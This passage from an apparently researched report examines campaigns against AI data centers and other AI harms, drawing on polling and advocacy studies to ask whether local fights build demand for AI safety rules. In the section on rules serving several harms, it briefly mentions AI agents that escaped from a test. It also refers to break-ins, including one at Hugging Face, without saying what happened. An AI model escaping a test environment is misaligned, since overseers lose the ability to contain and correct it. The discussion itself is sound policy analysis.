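A data center needs permits, which residents can try to block. More than 800 groups in 49 states are fighting about 1,500 planned data centers, according to Spotlight PA (2026). Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in three months. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, links the November votes to anger over utility costs and pollution, and to a years-long fight by Black environmental organizers.

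A small number of residents can force a vote. In Clarksville, Arkansas, 425 signatures were enough to put a bond issue of up to $50 billion for a data center on the December 1 ballot (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*). But that vote was on the financing, not directly on whether the company could build.

Companies can settle a dispute about electricity bills without building fewer data centers. In March, tech leaders went to Washington to commit to paying for the electricity they use, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Heatmap reports that voters became more likely to support AI data centers when the right-leaning Rainey Center told them about policies like this pledge.

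Clean power may have a similar effect. Voters supported data centers that run on it by a 25-point margin in Climate Power's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, and Pollution* (2026). Global Strategy Group's *Voters hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (2026), a June memo for Climate Power, also found voters receptive. Climate Power campaigns on climate policy, so it has an interest in that result. The Salata Institute found that quality of life matters more to people than bills, so a rate guarantee probably wouldn't win everyone over.

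### Extinction

Depending on the question, between 27% and 73% of Americans think extinction from AI is likely or are concerned about it, but extinction isn't part of any problem they already rank highly. They can blame the AI companies, but they lack somewhere to act, because no town council can stop a company from training a more powerful model, and a national government can do so only within its borders. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that PauseAI, the largest international group campaigning on extinction, drew about 300 people to its biggest protest, in London in February 2026.

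Extinction does have one advantage as an issue for a campaigner who wants to slow AI. Someone who believes that AI companies may kill everyone won't stop campaigning just because the companies have offered to pay for their own electricity.

### The harms side by side

The figures on worry come from different questions, so readers can't use them to rank the harms. Answers marked "inferred" rest on reasoning rather than a poll or test.

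| | Jobs | Children | Deepfakes | Electricity prices | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many worry | 71% expect fewer jobs | 61% expect harm to online safety | 63% very concerned | 38% expect harm to utility costs | 27% think it likely; 73% concerned about human survival |
| Priority it touches | The economy | Own family (inferred) | Crime (inferred) | Cost of living | None found |
| Someone to blame | Employers and AI companies | Chatbot companies | Makers of fakes, and websites (inferred) | Data center developers | AI companies (inferred) |
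| Place to act | Unions, for the few who belong | Courts, legislatures, school boards | Police and courts | Councils and local ballots | National governments |
| Remedy that would satisfy | New jobs | Age limits or damages (inferred) | Removal and punishment (inferred) | Rate guarantees or clean power | A halt or strict limits (inferred) |
| Missing evidence | Whether people want slower adoption | Which remedy parents want | Whether messages move people to act | Whether a rate guarantee ends opposition | How many would act if someone asked them |

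Campaigns against data centers have won far more local victories than campaigns on any of the other harms, even though fewer people expected AI to raise their bills than expected it to eliminate jobs. The most likely reason is that data centers need a permit from a local council, which has to answer to residents and makes its decision on a known date. A few hundred people can change the outcome. Job losses are spread over thousands of workplaces, so the people who worry about them rarely meet.

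### From daily worries to rules on catastrophic risk

Trippenbach and colleagues hope that campaigns on everyday concerns will also reduce the risk of extinction. They expect people who would ignore a warning about extinction to respond to one about jobs or children, which would make AI a more prominent public issue. Pressure from many different groups, which they call "policy demand", would then make politicians want to act. The resulting laws could require safety tests before release and independent audits, impose liability for harm and protect whistleblowers, all of which might also help prevent a catastrophe. Their model is the environmental movement, which brought together separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy.

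Daily concerns do get people involved, at least where someone wants to build a data center. It is less clear that they make AI as a whole a more important issue to people. In October, after months of these fights, about 1% of Americans named technology as the country's biggest problem. Residents may think their campaign is about bills or land, and Spotlight PA describes the movement as a series of separate fights that looks unified only from a distance.

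Politicians have responded. More than 100 communities had paused data centers by March, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, 2026). The New Republic counts the defeat of Utah's state senate president in a June primary as part of the backlash.

Politicians have mostly responded to the specific complaint people raised. Heatmap reports that state leaders have been more eager to fix electricity prices than to stop data center construction, and that Oregon and Vermont have passed rules to protect customers. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* acknowledges that public pressure has not yet produced safeguards for the most powerful AI systems.

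Trippenbach and colleagues recognize the danger that campaigns could stall after winning age limits or parental controls that calm the public without giving regulators any new capacity.

Andy Masley, a blogger who worries about advanced AI but thinks many complaints about data centers are false, suspects that the backlash against data centers could even make it harder to regulate AI models. A politician who has backed a moratorium can claim to have done something about AI, so anyone who then proposes rules for the models may seem to be asking for a second, unnecessary law. Masley says he is unsure about this, and nobody seems to have tested it.

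His argument that a local victory does little to slow AI is stronger. When one county rejects a data center, others usually compete for it. He cites an estimate by Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban in one state would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours, even if nobody built the blocked data centers elsewhere.

Companies train their most powerful models at perhaps a dozen sites, and Masley knows of none that has been blocked locally. Blocking other data centers mostly makes existing models slower and more expensive to use. Lost sales could eventually leave less money for training, but that is a slow and uncertain way to prevent a catastrophe.

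The bill from Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would stop data center construction nationwide until the country has safeguards on AI safety, workers and electricity prices, so a rate guarantee alone wouldn't be enough to restart construction. It would also ban exports of AI computing equipment to countries without safeguards of their own.

Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's office announced the House version of the moratorium bill in June (*Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). But the Associated Press had judged the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber (*Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, PBS News). People who joined the moratorium campaign over their utility bills may also lose interest once those bills are safe, long before Congress agrees on AI safety.

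### Rules that serve several harms

Some rules would help with more than one harm. If companies had to report serious incidents, one regulator would learn about both a chatbot that encouraged a teenager's suicide and AI agents that escaped from a test. A law on testing before release could cover both self-harm and deception, but these need different tests, and legislators moved by a child's death may require only the self-harm test. Liability is less useful against extinction, since nobody would be left to sue, but the threat of damages might make companies more careful about smaller disasters.

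Rules on testing and audits do little about jobs or electricity prices. A model that passes every safety test can still replace a translator, and may do so sooner because employers trust it. Audits won't lower power bills either. Organizing around harm to children is therefore a better way to win rules on testing than organizing around job loss or electricity prices, the harms most closely tied to household finances.

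Allies may also have their own policy goals. Schneier on Security's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026) argues that opposition to data centers should lead to state regulation of AI and a tax on AI computation. The tax might slow AI slightly by making training more expensive. But Schneier on Security's *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth* argues that campaigns should focus on corporate power, and dismisses "hyperbolic discussion of AI superintelligence". A coalition with that focus could achieve a lot without addressing extinction risk.

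### Whether concern carries over

People who worry about one harm from AI tend to worry about others. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analyzed a 2023 survey that asked 1,099 Americans whether AI was likely to cause extinction and whether it might harm them, other Americans and future generations. The answers were consistent enough to form a single scale, with an average correlation of about 0.65 between pairs of questions (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Scores on the scale correlated with support for slowing AI (0.60) and banning some advanced AI (0.64).

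This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a general dislike of AI could produce all of these answers. None of the questions named jobs, deepfakes or electricity.

Lundgren and Tallberg found that people chose rules putting safety ahead of innovation 12 percentage points more often than rules putting innovation ahead of safety. The preference was about equally strong for AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. A safety rule could therefore appeal to people whichever use of AI worries them, but the finding doesn't show that a campaign about one use makes people want rules on another.

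Brodeur and colleagues come closer to testing cause and effect. In their study, texts about AI's environmental harms slightly raised support for regulation, and texts about its environmental benefits lowered it. If a promise of clean power has the same effect as the texts about benefits, it could settle a local dispute but also weaken support for regulation.

The best real-world test found no sign that opposition to data centers increases demand for AI regulation. Opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points between spring and summer 2026, the largest change on any AI question in the surveys behind the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026). The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at 68%. If opposition to data centers easily turned into demand for AI regulation, that share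 should have risen. But four months may be too short to see the effect, and the question doesn't measure whether people who already wanted more regulation came to want it more strongly.

Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) interprets fights over data centers as a proxy for wider anxiety about AI's effect on jobs and daily life. Polling only partly supports this interpretation. According to RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted*, Gallup found that 50% of people concerned about a data center in their area cited its use of resources, and 14% cited negative views of AI itself.

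The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* asked about five possible influences on people's views of data centers, including AI development, and close to 80% of both supporters and opponents said all five had affected their view. Since the pollster supplied these reasons, AI itself is probably one of many reasons people oppose a data center, but seldom the main one.

### Arguing extinction directly

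Some campaigners would rather talk about extinction from the start, including Gabriel Alfour, who devised the campaign group ControlAI's plan for addressing extinction risk. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) argues that most of the public and most policymakers have never heard the case. He thinks people mostly need informing, and that other groups worry too much about respectability because they believe people need persuading. If he is right, extinction may have done badly in message tests partly because a sentence or two can't explain an unfamiliar idea.

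A small pilot study offers some encouragement. In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson had 100 Americans, 20 of them his friends and family, read one of four short explanations of catastrophic risk from AI. They spent about three minutes on the survey, and 79% said reading the explanation made them more concerned, while 81% said it made them more supportive of regulation. But the study had no control group, and participants reported how their own views had changed right after reading a text meant to change them.

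The better argument for directness is that different worries lead people to want different remedies. People worried about jobs mostly ask for new jobs, and an age limit may satisfy people worried about children. Someone who thinks nobody can yet control a more powerful AI has a reason to demand that companies stop building it. A campaigner who wants a halt but recruits people over electricity prices may lose them once they get a deal on those prices. Most people worried about jobs don't want a halt now, though unemployment could become severe enough to make them demand one.

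In the Existential Risk Observatory's small surveys, the share of Americans naming AI as a possible cause of extinction has also risen steeply since 2022. Since the summer's break-ins, campaigners have had real events to point to.

Most voters still don't want a halt. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, required safeguards won all six forced choices, including the one against a ban on more powerful systems, according to *The AI Safety Majority*. Direct campaigners would have to persuade people to support a halt, as well as convince them of the danger.

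People who fear extinction disagree about whether to campaign on other AI harms. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* quotes John Sherman, whose main concern is extinction but who thinks campaigners "have to take side roads". Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First expects the protests that matter to be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centers. The commentator Anton Leicht fears that a movement that took on every AI issue would drop extinction from its demands. But he doesn't favor campaigning directly on extinction either, because he doubts that a popular movement would help and prefers to rely on the credibility of experts.

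An organizer can also make both arguments in one conversation. Engagious built its script on the theory that talking about present concerns would earn the credibility to talk about catastrophe. In the first round, liberals found the catastrophic part fairly convincing, but conservatives doubted it even after hearing about present concerns. The script became more persuasive after Engagious added the Hugging Face break-in. The summary doesn't mention any group that heard about the break-in without the present concerns, so we can't tell from it whether starting with present concerns helped.

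Organizers have to be honest about whichever harm they start with. Masley argues that people who already find talk of extinction strange will have even less reason to believe it from a movement that recruits with false claims about water. He adds that, as far as he knows, no AI safety group recruits this way.

### A few people who care a lot

How strongly a few people care may matter more than how many worry, as gun owners and abortion campaigners have shown. On Jain's figures, about 2% of registered voters both think extinction from AI is likely and rank AI among their top two issues. That would be around 3.5 million of the roughly 174 million registered voters, although rounding alone means the true number could be 50% lower or higher. If one in a thousand of them came to a protest, it would be more than ten times the size of PauseAI's largest. Extinction campaigners seem to be limited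 more by a lack of ways to reach and organize these people than by a lack of people who care.

Trippenbach and colleagues sorted respondents in five countries into 20 groups to find the people most ready to act, and they recommend two. "Tech-Positive Urbanites", about 20 million people, are keen users of AI who worry about their own jobs and protest much more often than average. "World Guardians", about 31 million, vote and sign petitions, feel fairly safe in their jobs, and worry about what AI will do to society. A campaign on jobs would suit the Urbanites, while the Guardians might listen to a warning about extinction, since they already worry about other threats to society such as climate change. But respondents reported their own habits, so both groups may contain fewer activists than it seems.

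A committed minority also has more power when its members live close together. Four hundred people who could fill a council meeting if they were neighbors are easy for a senator to overlook when they are scattered across a state. They would also face a committed minority on the other side. Leading the Future, a network of political groups backed by investors and AI executives, has reported raising more than $75 million, according to Transformer.

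Masley's impression is that big AI companies mostly build elsewhere rather than fight local opposition. If so, residents have been winning partly because the companies had little to lose. A national limit on AI would leave those companies with nowhere else in the country to go, and they would fight it much harder.
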